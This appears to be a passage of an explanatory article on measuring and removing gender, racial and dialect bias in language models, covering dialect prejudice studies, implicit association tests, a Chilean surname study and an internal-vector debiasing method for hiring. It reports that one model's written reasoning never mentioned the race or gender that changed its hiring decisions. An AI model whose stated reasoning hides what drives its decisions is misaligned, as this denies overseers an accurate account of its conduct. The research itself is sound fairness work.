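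The model may still have kept track of the woman in the sentence, because the vector for "woman" could record her gender, and so could other directions in the vector for the job. The direction came from words whose gender is part of their meaning, and a model might record the gender of a particular plumber differently. The model was also small and learned from less than a hundredth as many words as the original BERT, which learned from about 3.3 billion. Dutch may explain part of the male default, because job words without a female ending were historically male and now refer to everyone.

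Spanish and French pose a further problem because every noun has a grammatical gender, as with the feminine "luna" ("moon") in Spanish. Removing a general gender direction might therefore damage grammatical information as well as reduce stereotypes. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, tried to isolate a direction for grammatical gender alone. They used nearly 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each language, and placed them in bland template sentences or in sentences from Wikipedia.

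The templates gave a purer grammatical direction than the natural sentences, where words for objects also pick up associations from the surrounding topics. Subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one also worked better than training a classifier to separate the two groups. A gender direction in a contextual model thus depends on the sentences and the method researchers use to find it.

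### Polite answers and prejudiced associations

Most people now use language models as chatbots, which companies train to avoid prejudiced statements. In this training, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they would rate highly. Critics object, much as Gonen and Goldberg did, that the training removes the visible prejudice and leaves the rest.

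In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested 12 models, the newest of which was GPT-4. They showed each model tweets in African American English or Standard American English and asked what the writer was like, without mentioning race. In one version, the tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as one beginning "I be so happy" and another beginning "I am so happy".

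The models associated the African American dialect with adjectives such as "lazy" and "stupid". These associations were more negative than any found in surveys of Americans since 1933. But when Hofmann and colleagues asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives. Other dialects and texts with random errors didn't produce the same pattern, so a general bias against non-standard writing can't explain the negative associations.

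The researchers compared GPT-3, trained without human feedback, with GPT-3.5, trained with it, to see what the feedback had changed. The adjectives for African Americans improved from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. The adjectives for speakers of the dialect hardly changed, from −1.15 to −1.03, and the difference was not statistically significant. The two models may differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

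The dialect also affected the models' decisions. In hypothetical trials where a tweet by the defendant was the only evidence, the models convicted 68.7% of speakers of African American English and 62.1% of speakers of Standard American English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose the death penalty over life in prison for 27.7% of speakers of African American English and 22.8% of speakers of Standard American English. These gaps show that dialect can influence a model's decisions, but they don't estimate the effect in a real trial, because no court would decide a case on a tweet alone.

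Hard debiasing of word vectors corrects the relation between "softball" and "she" but not the one between "softball" and "receptionist". In a close parallel, human feedback improved what the models said when a question mentioned race, but not how they responded to a dialect that indicates it. Hofmann and colleagues point out that common feedback datasets contain no examples that would teach a model to treat speakers of the two dialects equally.

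Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, looked for hidden associations with a written version of the Implicit Association Test. GPT-4 had done well on a standard bias test, correctly answering that there was not enough information in 98% of the questions that couldn't be answered. The new test instead gives a model a list of words and asks it to write one of two group names after each. The score is

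bias = (share of group A's words that fit its stereotype) + (share of group B's words that fit its stereotype) − 1

In one example, GPT-4 sorted 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy", giving seven to each. Five of the seven for "girl" were in the arts and humanities, and five of the seven for "boy" were in science and mathematics, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43. In another, GPT-4 assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", for the maximum score of 1.

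Across eight models, Bai and colleagues found such associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. But the score can exaggerate them because the instructions require a choice for every word. A model with only a slight preference for one answer could give that answer every time and get the maximum score. WEAT's effect size has a similar weakness.

Bai and colleagues also gave the models decisions to make. For example, a model would write profiles of a Black and a white job candidate and then recommend one for an executive position and the other for a secretarial one. GPT-4 was more likely to recommend the Black candidate for the secretarial job. Overall, the decisions tended to disadvantage marginalised groups, but the bias was weaker than in the word associations. Larger models had stronger associations but did not make more biased decisions.

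*Cross-Language Bias Examination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites further evidence that methods for reducing explicit bias may leave implicit associations unchanged. But the newest models Bai and colleagues tested were GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so their figures may not apply to models from late 2026.

### Do associations predict decisions?

The survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs* (2025) distinguishes implicit bias in word associations, in generated text and in decisions. Bai and colleagues reported that their association score predicted decisions better than embedding-based measures did. An August 2026 study of newer models had less favourable results for association tests.

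*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight language models with Chilean surnames, some of which are concentrated in the wealthy neighbourhoods of Santiago. In one task, the models divided 100 points between possible levels of social status for each surname, based on the person's likely school or university. In another, they scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant's qualifications appeared under both an elite surname and a common one.

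The table shows how many more points elite surnames received for high status and how much, in standard deviations, they changed an applicant's score. The study treated changes smaller than 0.10 standard deviations as negligible.

| Model | Status association | Effect on decisions | Shown to be negligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | +62.1 | 0.000 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +53.6 | +0.002 | Yes |
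| Mistral Medium 3.5 | +41.8 | −0.002 | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | +40.8 | −0.049 | No |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +36.9 | +0.031 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +10.0 | −0.021 | Yes |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +7.0 | +0.095 | No |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | +6.0 | −0.034 | No |

Gemini had the strongest association between elite surnames and high status, but essentially no bias in its decisions. The association wasn't hidden, since Gemini inferred high status from every elite surname even when the instructions allowed it to decline. In all eight models, rare surnames without elite connections received fewer status points than elite ones, so unfamiliarity can't explain the association.

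The correlation between association and decision effects was 0.20, but eight models are too few to estimate it well, and a standard confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. The decision effects were also so close to zero that they left the associations little to predict. The individual rows are better evidence, because they show that a strong association need not affect a decision.

Abdullah X's models scored one applicant at a time, using four kinds of relevant evidence and, in the main test, a fixed weight for each. Bai and colleagues instead asked models to choose between two people whose qualifications gave no reason to prefer either, because psychologists have found that implicit bias shows up more in comparisons. An association could affect a choice between nearly equal candidates without changing a decision that the evidence settles. Without the fixed weights, the surnames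 still made no significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The project ran over budget before it could repeat the tests or try them in English.

### Removing race and gender during a decision

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested language models on hiring by giving them real résumés with names that signalled different races and genders. The models showed almost no bias when the instructions were simple and warned against discrimination. Adding details such as a company's name and a description of its culture produced differences of up to 12% in interview rates, despite the same warnings. These differences consistently favoured Black and female candidates, the opposite of what stereotypes would suggest.

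Reading the models' written reasoning would not have revealed this bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed when the race or gender was changed, and its reasoning never mentioned either.

They then tried to remove race and gender from the vectors inside four openly available models. At each layer, they took the difference between the average vectors for two groups, adjusted it for how much each coordinate varied, and scaled it to a unit vector u. They changed each vector v to

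v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where b is halfway between the two groups' average components along u. If the averages are 3 for women and 1 for men, then b is 2, and every vector ends up with a component of 2. Neutralising would set it to zero. In early trials, setting it to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, perhaps because zero was far from the values they normally use.

The program makes this change for every word at every layer, so if a later layer reconstructs a person's race from other clues, the next edit can remove it again. Hard debiasing edits a word's vector only once, before any system uses it.

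Differences in interview rates fell below 1% in most cases and below 2.5% in all of them. The directions came from short invented scenarios, so they worked on a kind of text that wasn't used to find them. They also worked when the names were removed and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college, such as Howard University, or a mainly white one, such as Georgetown. Critics expected projection to miss this kind of indirect clue. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge used here to measure general ability, fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for two of the models and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the two Gemma-3 models.

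Karvonen and Marks did not try to erase every trace of race and gender, and a trained classifier might still recover both from the edited vectors. By Gonen and Goldberg's standard, the bias could count as hidden rather than removed. But Karvonen and Marks could test the hiring decision directly by submitting the same résumé under two names. People who publish word vectors usually can't do this, because they don't know which systems will use them. For a known hiring system, the gap in interview rates is better evidence of unfair treatment than what a classifier can recover.

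The results of testing decisions directly may not hold in situations the test leaves out. The warnings against discrimination had also worked until Karvonen and Marks added realistic details. One of the biases disappeared when models had to explain their reasoning, then returned when they were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. The internal edit passed every test Karvonen and Marks tried, but those tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, and typically left out detailed job descriptions.

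Karvonen and Marks describe an earlier, less successful attempt by Nguyen and Tan, which erased a set of race-related directions from two smaller models. It reduced bias by only about half, and the directions worked poorly when the wording of the prompt changed. Both methods require access to a model's internal vectors, so an employer that uses a closed model such as GPT-4o must rely on the company that runs it to make the change.
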